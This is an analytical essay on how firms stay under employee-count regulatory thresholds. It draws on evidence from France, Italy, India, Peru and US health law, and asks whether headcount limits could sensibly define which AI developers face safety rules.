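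The fitted line is about 9 percent lower above the threshold. Assuming θ is 0.8, a value from earlier research, a cost of 2.3 percent per worker would shrink each large firm by about 11 percent and produce that shift. The headline result, that the duties are equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour, comes from this calculation.

The result depends heavily on θ, which they could not estimate reliably from firm sizes. The same firm counts imply a burden of 5.9 percent if θ is 0.5, 1.7 percent if it is 0.85, and 0.7 percent if it is 0.9. The estimates also vary by industry, from 0.8 percent in business services to 3.5 percent in transport.

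The estimated fixed cost was −0.94 of a yearly wage. To explain the negative figure, Garicano and colleagues suggest that compulsory reporting may make firms keep better staff records and so save money elsewhere. Taken literally, the estimate means that a firm hiring its fiftieth worker pays 2.3 percent on all 50, or 1.15 yearly wages, and gets 0.94 back, for a net cost of about a fifth of a yearly wage. This is close to a 2.3 percent charge on each worker after the forty-first. The French pattern is therefore closer to a tax that grows with the firm than to the fixed compliance cost that usually justifies exempting small firms.

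Firms that had been at 50 or more employees in the previous five years still clustered at 49, which suggests that the cost is not mostly a one-time expense of setting up committees and systems. If it were, firms that had already paid it would have no reason to avoid crossing the threshold again.

### Who gains and who loses

In the model, the duties reduce large firms' demand for workers, so wages fall. Small firms benefit because they pay the lower wages and are exempt from the duties, and some people who would otherwise be employees start small firms. Large firms and workers lose. The size of the loss depends mostly on how far wages can fall in a country with a high minimum wage and strong unions.

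| Effect of the duties | Wages fully flexible | Wages fall by 70 percent of the flexible amount |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss, share of GDP | 1.3% | 3.4% |
| Cost of complying | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Lost output | 0.02% | 2.1% |
| Added unemployment | none | 2.6 points |
| Workers' expected pay | −1.8% | −3.9% |
| Profits of unconstrained small firms | +7.2% | +5.0% |
| Profits of firms held at 49 | +6.1% | +3.9% |
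| Profits of large firms | −1.2% | −3.3% |

If wages are flexible, nearly all of the 1.3 percent loss is the cost of complying, and almost none comes from firms being the wrong size. Counting all of that cost as waste assumes that nobody values works councils or safety committees. Garicano and colleagues reasoned that workers who value such protections would accept lower pay to get them, but found no drop in wages above the 50-employee threshold. They concede that the duties may have wider benefits, such as fewer accidents and lower public health costs.

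The additional two points of lost GDP come from unemployment, and the 70 percent figure behind them is debatable. It was chosen so that the duties would raise unemployment by 2.6 points, the entire gap between French and American structural unemployment. The two countries differ in many other ways, so this probably attributes too much to one threshold. Two other ways of setting the figure, one based on the French minimum wage and one on a finance ministry model, gave similar values and GDP losses of 3.7 and 4.0 percent. Letting firms replace workers with machines lowered the main estimate to about 2.5 percent.

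### The same firms in the payroll records

Employers fill in the employee count on the tax form themselves. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, rebuilt the count from the declarations that employers must file for each worker so that social security schemes can calculate pensions and other benefits. These records show when each job started and ended, so they could calculate what the form asks for, the average number of employees on the last day of each quarter, for each firm from 2002 to 2015. In the rebuilt figures, the spike at 49 disappears and the number of firms changes smoothly through 50. The spike also disappears when they count full-time equivalents, which is closer to the legal definition.

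The researchers then compared each firm's declared headcount with its payroll records. Even far from the threshold, only 10 to 20 percent of firms declared exactly the number in the records, though in about half of all cases the difference was at most one employee. Careless errors should be no more common at 50 employees than at 40. But the share of firms declaring too few workers rose from about 50 percent to about 70 percent as the true count reached the threshold. Roughly one in five firms just past the threshold therefore seems to under-report because of it.

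The sizes of the errors also suggest that the underreporting is deliberate. The share of firms declaring one worker too few jumps where the payroll count is 50, the share declaring two too few jumps at 51, and the share declaring three too few jumps at 52, so the declared figure is 49 in each case. The pattern continues for firms with more than 70 workers.

Another explanation is that the tax figures are right and the payroll figures are noisy, so that a real cluster of firms at 49 workers is spread over neighbouring sizes. Some firms with 49 workers would then appear in the payroll data with 50, and others with 48. Those shown with 48 would seem to have declared one worker too many in the tax data, so the number of firms that seem to over-declare by one would jump at a payroll count of 48. Askenazy and colleagues found no such jump, and no staircase pattern among firms that over-declared.

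### Why a false figure works

A firm risks little by reporting a false headcount on its tax form. The headcount does not normally affect the tax the firm owes, so tax inspectors have no reason to check it. The data were of such poor quality that France's statistics office replaced them with payroll data where it could. After 2010 the headcount helped determine how one local tax was divided between towns, but the penalty was only €200 for each missing worker. By contrast, errors in payroll filings can bring heavy fines and may affect an employee's pension.

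The labour code uses a different count from the tax figure to determine which firms must have a works council, but the tax figure still matters because hardly anyone can see the legal count. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, a policy brief by Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), explains that the declared number also appears in the accounts that firms file with commercial courts, and that free websites publish the resulting size class. A union trying to identify firms that should have a works council has little other information. Within a firm, only an auditor appointed by the works council was entitled to all the data for the legal calculation, so workers needed a council before they could prove that they were entitled to one.

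One lawsuit shows how hard it could be to prove whether a firm had reached 50 employees. In 2009, some workers sued their employer for profit-sharing payments they said it had owed since 2005. The works council's auditor calculated that the firm had 50.31 employees in November 2004, while the employer's auditor calculated 49.98. France's highest civil court ruled for the workers in June 2017.

Compliance follows the headcount that firms declare. Askenazy and colleagues report that the share of firms with a works council, or at least an attempt to elect one, jumps from about 25 percent to 60 percent when the declared headcount reaches 50. The share does not jump when the full-time-equivalent count reaches 50. More than half of firms with about 70 full-time equivalents had filed no election report. Profit-sharing payments follow the same pattern.

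### Whether the cost estimates survive

Garicano and colleagues' model already allows for errors in the employee count, which explains why the bulge starts at around 46 workers and why some firms sit just above 50. But it assumes the errors are random, equally likely to be too high or too low, and unrelated to the threshold. In the payroll comparison, the errors go in one direction and become more common exactly where the duties begin.

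They also argued that outright cheating could not explain their results. France had 2,190 inspectors in 2009, about one for every hundred firms with at least ten employees, and a worker with a contract and pension rights is hard to hide. This is a good argument that firms were not hiding workers, but a firm can declare 49 employees on its tax form while legally paying all 53 and registering each for a pension. Askenazy and colleagues searched thousands of pages of French labour inspectorate reports and found no sign that the inspectorate checked firms' sizes.

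Their other argument was that firms near the threshold behave differently in ways they have no reason to misreport. Investment per worker and measured productivity both rise just below 50, as they would if firms were using machines instead of hiring a fiftieth employee. But both measures depend on the declared headcount. A firm with 52 workers that declares 49 will appear to invest 6 percent more per worker than it does, and to produce the same output with less labour. Misreporting could therefore create both increases. Askenazy and colleagues found no difference in productivity at the threshold when they measured labour from payroll data. Hours per worker also rise by 3.6 percent, but that figure combines tax and payroll data, so it may have the same problem.

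Garicano and colleagues have a stronger defence, because they ran their model on payroll data. For 2002, the estimated burden was 2.0 percent using tax records, 2.1 percent using payroll headcount on 31 December, and 2.2 percent using full-time equivalents. In their online appendix, they acknowledge that the spike is less pronounced in the payroll files, but say that the line still shifts downward. The estimate hardly changes when the spike shrinks, because the shift determines the cost per worker.

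The two teams therefore disagree about whether the number of firms drops above 50. Askenazy and colleagues see no drop in graphs of firms with 30 to 70 employees, but a fall of 9 percent spread over ten or more sizes could be hard to see there. Garicano and colleagues fit a line from 10 to 1,000 employees and assume that it would be straight without the duties. If it would actually curve, as in the log-normal pattern in the World Bank's guide to bunching, some of the curve could be counted as a cost of the duties. The 2 percent estimate has support beyond the spike, but it depends on the assumption of a straight line.

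The welfare figures are less secure. In the main version of the model, about 3 percent of firms avoid the duties by staying at 49 employees and about 10 percent comply, so most of the loss comes from larger firms bearing the cost and from the unemployment that follows. Those calculations assume that firms above the threshold obey the law, and the works council figures suggest that many do not. Askenazy and colleagues conclude that the true loss may be smaller, but give no figure of their own. They also question whether a manager's behaviour reveals what the duties cost the firm. A works council takes some power from the manager, who may avoid one for that reason even if it costs the firm little.

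Their direct comparison of profits suggests that part of the cost is a transfer. Firms declaring 40 to 49 employees earned about €6,400 in profit per employee, and those declaring 50 or more earned about €5,300, a difference of roughly €55,000 a year for a firm of 50. They attribute about €40,000 of this to works councils and profit-sharing. That seems too high, because they put the works council's budget at €29,000, but 0.2 percent of a wage bill of about €1.5 million is €3,000. Correcting this leaves about €30,000, most of which is profit-sharing that goes to workers and is not lost to the economy.

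They also followed firms with 50 to 54 workers in the payroll data over time, comparing those that declared fewer than 50 with those that declared 50 or more. The firms that under-declared had been growing faster beforehand, and afterwards the two groups grew at about the same rate. Ten years later, the under-declarers were almost as likely as the other firms to declare 50 or more. Many firms therefore seem to misreport to delay the duties for a few years while they continue to hire. The two groups had different histories, so the comparison cannot prove that the threshold has no effect on growth. Real headcounts also changed slightly less from year to year just below the threshold, which suggests that some firms do hold back on hiring.

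### Innovation near the line

A headcount threshold could also affect what firms invent. A successful new product usually makes a firm want to hire, so a firm with 48 employees gains less from one if reaching 50 brings new duties. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2021), by Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen, found that the share of French firms that innovate falls sharply just below 50 employees, and that when demand rises, these firms increase their innovation less than others do. It estimated that the duties reduce innovation across the economy by a little over 5 percent, and that the loss is in incremental improvements, not radical inventions.

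Askenazy and colleagues point out that the innovation study relied entirely on headcounts from tax declarations. Given the payroll finding, some of its firms "just below 50" were really above the threshold. This does not obviously explain the dip in innovation. The firms that under-declare had been growing quickly, and if fast-growing firms innovate more, including them should have raised the innovation rate at 49. But the proposed mechanism looks weaker, because a firm that can hire its fifty-fifth worker while declaring 49 has less reason to turn down a growth opportunity, so the 5 percent estimate should be treated with caution. Askenazy and colleagues measured growth, profits and productivity but not innovation, so their results do not settle the question.

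### The 2019 reform and the source of the count

France changed its counting rules with the PACTE law of May 2019, whose supporters cited research by Garicano and colleagues. Some duties, including profit-sharing, now apply only after a firm has been above the threshold for five consecutive years. According to the policy brief, this should remove part of the motive for misreporting, since a firm that crosses the threshold during a temporary surge in orders no longer takes on these duties.

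The reform could help settle the dispute. If firms misreport mainly to avoid crossing the threshold during temporary peaks, the spike at 49 employees in tax declarations should shrink after the change. If it persists, the more likely explanation is that managers want to avoid starting the five-year period. Other changes complicate a before-and-after comparison. Since August 2016, firms that declare fewer than 50 employees have been able to keep their accounts confidential, and after 2017 France merged works councils with other staff bodies.

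Lawmakers setting a headcount limit for AI developers would face the same choice of data source. A company can easily keep its headcount at 49 in a self-reported figure that has no other use and carries no penalty for error. Payroll filings are much harder to manipulate because employees, pension funds and tax collectors all rely on them. The French state already held payroll records that could have identified most of the firms breaking the rules, but its labour inspectors did not use them for that purpose.

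## The ways firms keep their employee count low

Firms can easily stay below a threshold by declaring a false number of employees, as many French firms did at the 50-employee threshold. They also keep the real number low by not hiring, using workers the law does not count, cutting hours, or dividing one business among several companies. Legislators can counter most of these tactics with counting rules, some of which work much better than others.

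### Holding back on hiring

Italian law makes dismissal harder for firms with more than 15 employees. Schivardi and Torrini (2008), in *Identifying the effects of firing restrictions through size-contingent differences in regulation*, used records linking firms to their workers to measure how a firm's chance of growing varies with its size. Near the threshold, that chance was about 2 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. They then used the probabilities of moving between sizes to estimate the long-run distribution of firm sizes, and found that the effect on it was modest.

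The evidence on the French threshold is less settled. Gourio and Roys (2014), in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, modelled the threshold as a one-off cost when a firm first reaches 50 employees, plus a payroll tax in every period it stays above the threshold. The values that best reproduced the drop in the number of firms at 50 were a one-off cost of about one year's average salary and a tax of only 0.04 percent. Garicano and colleagues instead estimated a recurring tax of 2.3 percent, based mostly on the number of much larger firms.

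The difference between one-off and recurring costs matters for safety law because some duties, such as writing a first safety framework, are mostly one-off, and others, such as a yearly audit, recur. Some French firms that had already been above the 50-employee threshold cluster at 49, which is evidence against a purely one-off cost. Gourio and Roys estimate that abolishing the rule would raise output per worker by slightly under 0.3 percent, or by about a tenth of that if new firms can enter easily.

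American unemployment insurance is a better experiment, because the threshold changed in some states and not in others. Federal law originally covered employers with eight or more workers, though about half the states also covered smaller ones. In 1954 Congress lowered the federal threshold to four. *Distortionary Consequences of Size-Based Mandates* (Barrueto-Silva, Tuttle and Uribe-Castro, 2026) compares states where the change brought in new employers with states that already covered them. In the newly covered states, the number of employers with four to seven workers fell sharply and the number with three or fewer rose. The number with 8 to 19 workers also rose somewhat, apparently because firms no longer had a reason to stay at seven to avoid coverage.

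Some of this could have been misreporting, but the size data came from a federal tax form that every employer filed, whether or not unemployment insurance covered it. Congress extended coverage to nearly all private employers from 1972, which removed the incentive to stay at three employees, but firm sizes in the two groups of states still differed visibly in the mid-1980s and converged only in the 1990s.

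A law can average headcount over a longer period so that a firm cannot avoid an obligation by dipping below the threshold on the day of the count. India's Industrial Disputes Act used the average number of workers per working day over the preceding twelve months, and the American health insurance mandate uses the average over the previous calendar year. Averaging does not affect a firm that stays at 49 employees for a decade under a threshold of 50.

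### Contract and agency workers

For most of the period economists have studied, the Industrial Disputes Act required an Indian manufacturing plant with more than 100 workers to get government permission before it laid anyone off. The rule protected only permanent workers, so a plant could send contract workers back to their staffing company without permission.

*Contract Labor and Establishment Growth in India* (Bertrand, Hsieh and Tsivanidis, 2025) examines how plants used this gap. Between 2000 and 2015, the share of contract workers rose from 21 to 40 percent at plants with more than 100 workers, and from 14 to 17 percent at plants with fewer than 50.

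A 1970 statute was supposed to keep contract workers out of a plant's core, permanent tasks. It left unclear whether a plant that broke the rule had to take those workers onto its permanent staff, and in 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that it did not. Large plants' use of contract labour began growing faster around then. Bertrand and colleagues compared districts by how much staffing employment there was nearby in 1990. In districts with twice as much, the contract share rose by about 0.8 percentage points more after 2001, and the average plant's workforce grew by about 3 to 4 percent more. The size distribution of service firms, which the layoff rule did not cover, showed no comparable change.

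The plants in this study grew past 100 workers by using contract workers, whom the layoff rule did not protect. Bertrand and colleagues estimate that easier access to contract labour raised productivity in Indian manufacturing by 7.3 percent. It also leaves a large share of the workforce without the protection the law was written to give.

Firms probably don't use contract workers only to avoid the layoff rule. Singh and Soundararajan (2026) point out that the share of contract workers kept rising over the last decade, even after several states had raised the threshold and employers had gained the option of fixed-term contracts. If avoidance were the only reason, relaxing the rule should have slowed that growth. Bertrand and colleagues also found that contract workers hold down the wages of permanent staff at large plants, which gives firms another reason to use them.

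Firms in Peru can stay below a profit-sharing threshold by using workers who do not legally count as employees. Firms with more than 20 employees must share between 5 and 10 percent of their pre-tax profits with staff, so a manufacturer with 1 million soles in pre-tax profit owes 100,000 once it has its twenty-first employee. The law counts only people with a formal employment contract, which excludes consultants, trainees, commission workers, family members and anyone hired through a third party. *Size Dependent Policies, Informality and Misallocation* (Dabla-Norris, Jaramillo Mayor and colleagues, 2018) found more firms than expected just below the threshold, and the break was sharper in the survey that separated these workers from salaried staff. In the paper's model, the option to use uncounted workers does not reduce the rule's cost to the economy, because medium-sized firms hire more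 of them and correspondingly fewer formal employees.

A law can stop firms from using outside workers to keep their headcount low by counting those workers at the firm where they work, as French law does with agency workers. India instead banned certain uses of contract labour, but the ban had little force after 2001. Bertrand and colleagues cite a 2015 survey of about 100 plants in the state of Haryana, in which most plants that used contract workers had them working alongside permanent ones.

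### Shorter hours

The US Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires employers with 50 or more full-time equivalents to offer health insurance to everyone who averages at least 30 hours a week. An employer that offers none can owe a penalty, set in 2017 at $2,265 for each full-time employee after the first 30. A firm without coverage that goes from 49 full-time employees to 50 can therefore owe 20 penalties. These penalties are not tax-deductible, so Mulligan (2020), in *The Employer Penalty, Voluntary Compliance, and the Size Distribution of Firms*, calculates that the fiftieth hire could cost as much as $68,987 on top of that person's pay.

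Mulligan used a 2017 survey of 745 small businesses, which reported their size and insurance before the survey mentioned the Affordable Care Act. Between 2012 and 2016, the size distribution changed little except among businesses with 40 to 74 employees, where the change was closely related to whether they offered insurance. Firms that already offered it had no penalty to avoid. He estimates that 28,000 to 50,000 businesses were staying below 50 employees because of the mandate and had cut roughly 250,000 positions, or five to nine each. The sample is too small to distinguish firms with 48 employees from those with 49. In a larger government survey, the share of jobs in firms just below 50 employees rose above its usual range from 2015 to 2017 and returned to that range by 2018, possibly because the authorities were slow to collect the penalty.

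Splitting full-time jobs into part-time ones does not help a firm get below 50 employees, because the act counts part-time workers in proportion to their hours, with 30 hours a week as one full-time equivalent. An employer that turns ten 40-hour jobs into twenty 20-hour jobs raises its count from 10 to about 13. But the duty to offer insurance covers only people who average at least 30 hours a week, so a firm already above 50 can lower its costs by keeping workers at 29 hours.

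*Effects of the Affordable Care Act on Part-Time Employment* (Dillender, Heinrich and Houseman, 2022) measures this response by comparing the rest of the country with Hawaii, where a stricter state mandate from 1974 already covered anyone working more than 20 hours. It estimates that the act pushed an additional 500,000 to 700,000 workers in shops, hotels and restaurants into short-hours jobs they did not want, or 17 to 24 percent of the workers in those industries whose hours were at risk. One small state is a weak comparison group, particularly in industries that depend on tourism, and two earlier studies of national data found no clear overall rise in part-time work.

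Dillender and colleagues have a reasonable explanation for the earlier results. The mandate newly covered the jobs of at most 5 percent of American workers, so a study that cannot detect a one-percentage-point rise in part-time work could miss a change affecting a fifth of those workers. Dillender, Heinrich and Houseman (2014) had earlier noted patterns in the use of temporary agency staff that were consistent with firms avoiding the mandate.

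The act averages a worker's hours over twelve months, so an employer can't avoid its requirements by cutting hours briefly. The employer has to keep the average under 30 hours for the whole year, and evidently many were willing to do that.

### Several companies instead of one

A business with 90 employees could split into two companies with 45 each to stay under an employee limit. Direct evidence of this is scarce because company records rarely show which small firms share an owner. Dabla-Norris and colleagues include splitting in their model of Peru, and the gap in firm sizes above 20 employees is consistent with it, but they could not observe individual firms splitting.

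Legal systems respond in two ways when a firm splits into smaller companies. One is to count everyone under common control, as American health law does. A lawyer quoted in Fisher Phillips' *Legal Loopholes to Skirt the Cost of Health Reform* (2012) explained that the 50-employee test applies to the controlling interest, not to each incorporated entity. He also doubted that many owners would reorganise a business just to stay under the threshold. The other way is to ask why the companies are separate. EPGD Law's *Can You Create Separate Entities to Avoid Federal Employment Laws?* describes *Papa v. Katy Industries*, a federal appeals case on whether to count affiliated companies' employees together under employment discrimination law. The court was willing to do so if an owner had split up a business to escape the law, but a worker would have to prove that purpose.

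The European definition of a small firm counts the staff of any controlling company, whether or not the firm was structured to stay under the limit. A company that owns between 25 and 50 percent of the firm is a "partner enterprise", and the same percentage of its staff counts. A laboratory with 150 employees that is 30 percent owned by a company with 1,000 would have a legal headcount of 150 + 300 = 450, over the limit of 250. Venture capital funds can own up to half of a firm without adding to its headcount, as long as they do not control it, so a laboratory financed by such funds usually counts only its own staff.

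### Corrupt enforcement

Inspectors who take bribes may make a threshold more expensive to cross, even though a firm could pay a little and ignore the rules. Amirapu and Gechter (2020), in *Labor Regulations and the Cost of Corruption*, found signs of this in India, where an establishment with ten workers had to register with the government, meet safety requirements, pay social insurance and deal with labour inspectors. Among almost 42 million establishments in the 2005 Economic Census, there were fewer with ten or more workers, across the whole range of sizes, than the pattern among smaller establishments would predict.

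Owners told Amirapu and Gechter that they ushered employees out of the back door when an inspector arrived. The two therefore adapted the model that Garicano and colleagues had built for France so that firms could also misreport their headcount. They assumed that each additional worker is harder to hide than the last, so hidden workers become a trivial share of a large firm's workforce and the true cost of the rules can be estimated from the number of large firms. They estimated that the rules acted like a 35 percent increase in the cost of each worker, compared with 101 percent when the model left out misreporting.

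The cost varied widely among establishments subject to the same rules. It was statistically indistinguishable from zero for government-owned establishments, about 33 percent for most private owners outside disadvantaged groups, and 89 percent for owners from the Scheduled Castes, historically the most excluded groups in Indian society. It was higher in states with more corruption and lower in states that had curbed inspectors' powers, for example by limiting them to one visit a year. These are associations across about twenty states, so other differences between the states could be responsible. But corrupt inspectors could plausibly have raised the cost, because some of the rules were so antiquated that an inspector could always find a violation. One rule, for example, required drinking water to be kept in earthen pots and did not accept a water cooler.

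At 100 workers, where the layoff rule began, Amirapu and Gechter found an added cost of only 3 percent, which could easily be zero. This is surprising because firms moved heavily into contract labour at the same threshold. The most likely explanation is that contract labour had already made the threshold easy to cross, and the census could not separate contract workers from permanent ones. There can therefore be a good deal of avoidance even where the distribution of firm sizes is smooth. Naugler (2026) found no bunching below ten formal employees in Vietnam after the government raised penalties there, and models firms as switching to unregulated labour instead.

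### What an AI developer could do

AI developers already use some of these options for reasons unrelated to a threshold. Many pay outside companies whose workers label data and rate a model's answers. A rule like France's would count an agency engineer working in the developer's office, but it would be a stretch to apply it to the employees of a labelling company abroad that sells finished data to several customers. Similarly, the technicians who run a rented data centre work for the cloud provider. A developer can therefore depend on many people while employing few, and these workers are left out of its headcount only because their work really is another company's business.

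Affiliate rules would stop a large company from avoiding an employee limit by placing its training team in a subsidiary with 40 employees. Under the European definition, they would also add part of a cloud provider's staff to a laboratory's headcount if the provider owned at least a quarter of the laboratory. But these rules depend on ownership, and AI companies have moved people and technology without it. In March 2024, Microsoft licensed the models of Inflection AI, a start-up, and hired two of its founders and most of its staff without buying the company. After such a deal, the seller can still hold a powerful model with only a handful of employees, and no shareholding connects it to the buyer. Competition lawyers usually discuss these deals as a way to avoid merger review, and there is no evidence that anyone has used one to stay below an employee limit.

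Fast growth creates another gap because some rules apply only after a firm has stayed above the headcount threshold for a set period, which is two years in the European definition and five for some French duties. These waiting periods suit a manufacturer that adds three workers a year, but an AI laboratory can grow from a few dozen people to several hundred, and train more than one generation of models, before they end.

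Cutting employees' hours would not benefit a developer. A headcount in full-time equivalents already adjusts for part-time work, and safety duties are owed to the public, so they impose no per-worker cost that shorter hours could reduce.

### How strong the motive would be

Nobody has measured how developers would respond to an employee limit, but the French model gives a rough answer. Suppose safety duties began at 50 employees and cost a hypothetical $2 million a year, and that each employee costs the developer *w* = $500,000 a year. If the exponent for returns to scale is 0.5, as in the earlier illustration, a firm whose ideal size is *n* and which stops at 49 loses

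*w* × (√*n* − √49)²

A firm with an ideal size of 81 employees loses $500,000 × (9 − 7)², or exactly $2 million, by stopping at 49. Every firm with an ideal size between 50 and 81 therefore does better to stop at 49. With an exponent of 0.8, the value Garicano and colleagues preferred, the range extends to about 106.

High pay weakens the motive to stay below the threshold. If employees cost $100,000 each, the same $2 million would deter firms that would otherwise employ up to about 132 people from crossing it. If they cost $1 million each, it would deter only those that would otherwise employ up to about 71. When staff are expensive, a developer that wants 30 more expects them to add so much value that $2 million is small by comparison. Still, $2 million is about 29 times the largest cost Mulligan calculated for the fiftieth hire under American health law, which was apparently enough to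 keep tens of thousands of businesses below 50 employees.

These figures assume that a developer that stops at 49 employees goes without the extra work. The choice is much easier for a developer that can buy the work from people the law does not count. The table keeps the cost of $500,000 per employee and the exponent of 0.5, and assumes that uncounted workers are just as productive but cost somewhat more.

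| Extra cost of uncounted work | Largest ideal size at which avoiding the duties pays | Workforce such a firm would use |
|---|---|---|
| No uncounted work available | 81 | 49 employees |
| 10 percent | 98 | 49 employees and 32 others |
| 5 percent | 135 | 49 employees and 74 others |
| None | Any size | 49 employees and as many others as it likes |

So the price of the substitute matters at least as much as the price of the duties. The motive to keep headcount low could be stronger than the table suggests, because a duty that delayed a model's release might cost a fast-growing company far more than the auditor's fee, and some founders would pay to avoid disclosure itself.

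### AI agents in place of employees

Firms can also keep their employee count low by using AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision and don't count as employees. Firms have replaced counted staff with machines before. In the states that the 1954 change affected, Barrueto-Silva and colleagues found that manufacturers' value added per worker and use of capital both rose while labour's share of output fell. Capital per worker rose only in states whose industries already relied heavily on machinery, so the response depended on whether a machine could do the job. Agents can do a wide and growing range of jobs at a software company.

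Firms also have reasons to use agents other than staying under a legal threshold. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) used résumés and job advertisements from about 285,000 American firms and found that junior employment fell at firms that adopted generative AI relative to those that did not. The decline came mostly from hiring fewer juniors, not from dismissing more of them. Adopters may differ from other firms in ways that also affect hiring, but a labour-law threshold is an unlikely cause, since both groups were under the same federal laws.

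In principle, the table can help separate the two motives. If an agent does a task more cheaply than an employee, the developer would use it even without a threshold, so its small headcount is not avoidance. If the agent costs more or does the work worse, and the developer uses it anyway to stay at 49 employees, the threshold is the reason. Payroll alone would not show which motive applies to a developer with 49 employees and a large bill for agents.

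Whether a developer keeps its headcount low to escape the law or for other reasons hardly matters for public safety, because the exemption would cover it either way and its model would be equally dangerous. The reason does matter for judging the law's economic costs, since only a developer trying to escape the law has distorted its business because of it.

Employee-counting rules have no established way to count AI agents. A full-time equivalent measures human hours, and there is no agreed number of hours for a program that can run as one copy in the morning and a thousand in the afternoon. A legislature could convert a firm's spending on agents into notional employees, but this would be equivalent to a spending threshold and more complicated.

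There are too few frontier developers to infer which motive explains a spike at 49 employees. A legislature could raise the limit and see whether small developers start hiring, but the American evidence suggests the result would be hard to interpret. At least a decade after the four-employee threshold disappeared, firm sizes in the affected states still reflected it.

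## What employee count says about an AI developer

Even if no developer hid workers, split its company or turned down hires to stay under an employee limit, the limit would work as a safety rule only if developers with more staff tended to pose more danger. They do to some extent, because the companies with the strongest models employ thousands of people. But companies with a few hundred staff are only months behind them, and a team of ten can add a good deal to a model that somebody else paid for.

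### Staff numbers and model quality

Staff counts for AI companies are rough. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of them, tries to count full-time permanent staff and leaves out part-time data contractors. For a company like Google, it counts only the main AI division, which omits support staff whose counterparts at OpenAI are counted. Companies also outsource different amounts of work. The counts are therefore useful for telling a company of 300 employees from one of 5,000, but not from one of 350.

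Fairly good headcount figures are available for the two largest independent developers. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), citing the company's registration filing for its stock-market listing. OpenAI had 4,500 in March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees* (2026).

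Figures for smaller developers are older and less certain. For DeepSeek, the table below uses the number of contributors the company listed in its technical report on the V3 model. The numbers for Moonshot, Mistral and Arcee AI, an American start-up, come from press reports.

One way to compare models is by how much earlier a closed model, available only through its developer's service, got the same score on an index of many tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* does this for open-weight models, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The table uses that measure where it exists. The limits of 250 and 750 staff come from the European definitions of a small or medium-sized enterprise and a small mid-cap, respectively.

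| Developer | Staff | Its best model against the closed frontier | Limits it would fall under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcee AI | About 30 (January 2026) | About level with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model released nine months earlier, in the company's own tests | 50, 250 and 750 |
| DeepSeek | About 200 (December 2024) | V3 was 9.8 months behind; V4 Pro, in 2026, was 2.2 months behind | 250 and 750 |
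| Moonshot | About 300 (start of 2026) | Kimi K3.1 Pro was about 3 months behind in December 2026 | 750 |
| Mistral | About 350 (September 2025) | Behind the leading Chinese open-weight models | 750 |
| OpenAI | 4,500 (March 2026) | At the frontier | None |
| Anthropic | 5,300 (September 2026) | At the frontier | None |

The staff dates and model dates don't always match. Mistral and Moonshot have probably grown since, and either could now be nearer to 750.

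Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, calculated the three-month figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 from Artificial Analysis scores. Other measures put open-weight models further behind. On Epoch AI's index, they have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, and the gap in scores was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so three months may understate the lag.

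The table contains the best argument for a headcount threshold. A limit of 50 employees would exempt only one of the six developers, and that one is far from the frontier. Even a limit of 750 would not exempt any developer that sets the frontier. If legislators cared only about the most capable model in the world at any moment, headcount would be a reasonable way to identify its developer.

The state laws define a catastrophic risk by deaths and damage, regardless of how good other models are. A model three months behind the frontier can do roughly what the best model could do three months ago. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working one-click exploits before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. An attacker can download the model and use it without any staff.

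### The same headcount at different dates

A fixed employee limit also exempts stronger models every year. OpenAI had 52 employees in 2016, according to a tax form in Epoch AI's records, two years before it released its first GPT model. A 50-employee threshold would have covered OpenAI then, but would not cover the 30 people at Arcee who trained a 400-billion-parameter model a decade later.

Anthropic passed the limits of 250 and 750 employees in about two years. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that it had 85 employees at the start of 2023 and 300 towards the end of that year. It had about 940 at the end of 2024. In early 2023, a limit of 250 would have exempted Anthropic but covered OpenAI, which had 375 employees that February.

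About 200 people built DeepSeek's V3, which matched Claude 3 Opus on the Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic had somewhere between 300 and 940 employees when it released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. In early 2026, Moonshot had about as many employees as Anthropic had in late 2023, but a much more capable model. The average danger at a given headcount therefore keeps rising, and a legislature would have to keep lowering its headcount limit to cover the same abilities.

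Much of the recent hiring has little to do with making models more capable. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) links OpenAI's expansion to its effort to sell to businesses, and Engadget lists sales staff and specialists who help customers use the products among the planned hires. Anthropic spent $3.2 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026 and $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, so an employee count leaves out the larger part of what goes into a model.

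Sales staff are relevant to safety for closed models, since a company with many salespeople has many users, and more users means more chances for misuse. This argument for headcount doesn't apply to open-weight models, because a laboratory of 200 people can put one on the internet and reach anyone who wants to download it.

### How a small team gets a capable model

Training from scratch is the most expensive way to develop a model, and DeepSeek's V3 is the best-known example of doing it cheaply. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that each token, or fragment of text, passes through only part of the network. It has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, so training it took a small fraction of the arithmetic that a conventional model of that size would need.

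DeepSeek reported that the final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, or about 57 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek said in the same report that this excluded its earlier research and experiments with architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries.

Estimates of how much this omits are guesswork. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, estimate that as much as 90 percent of a model's true cost comes before the final run. If V3 were typical, its total cost would be closer to $56 million. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and opposes rules that would cover them, but this estimate makes small developers' spending look higher, and others in the industry make similar claims about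 the cost of failed runs and experiments.

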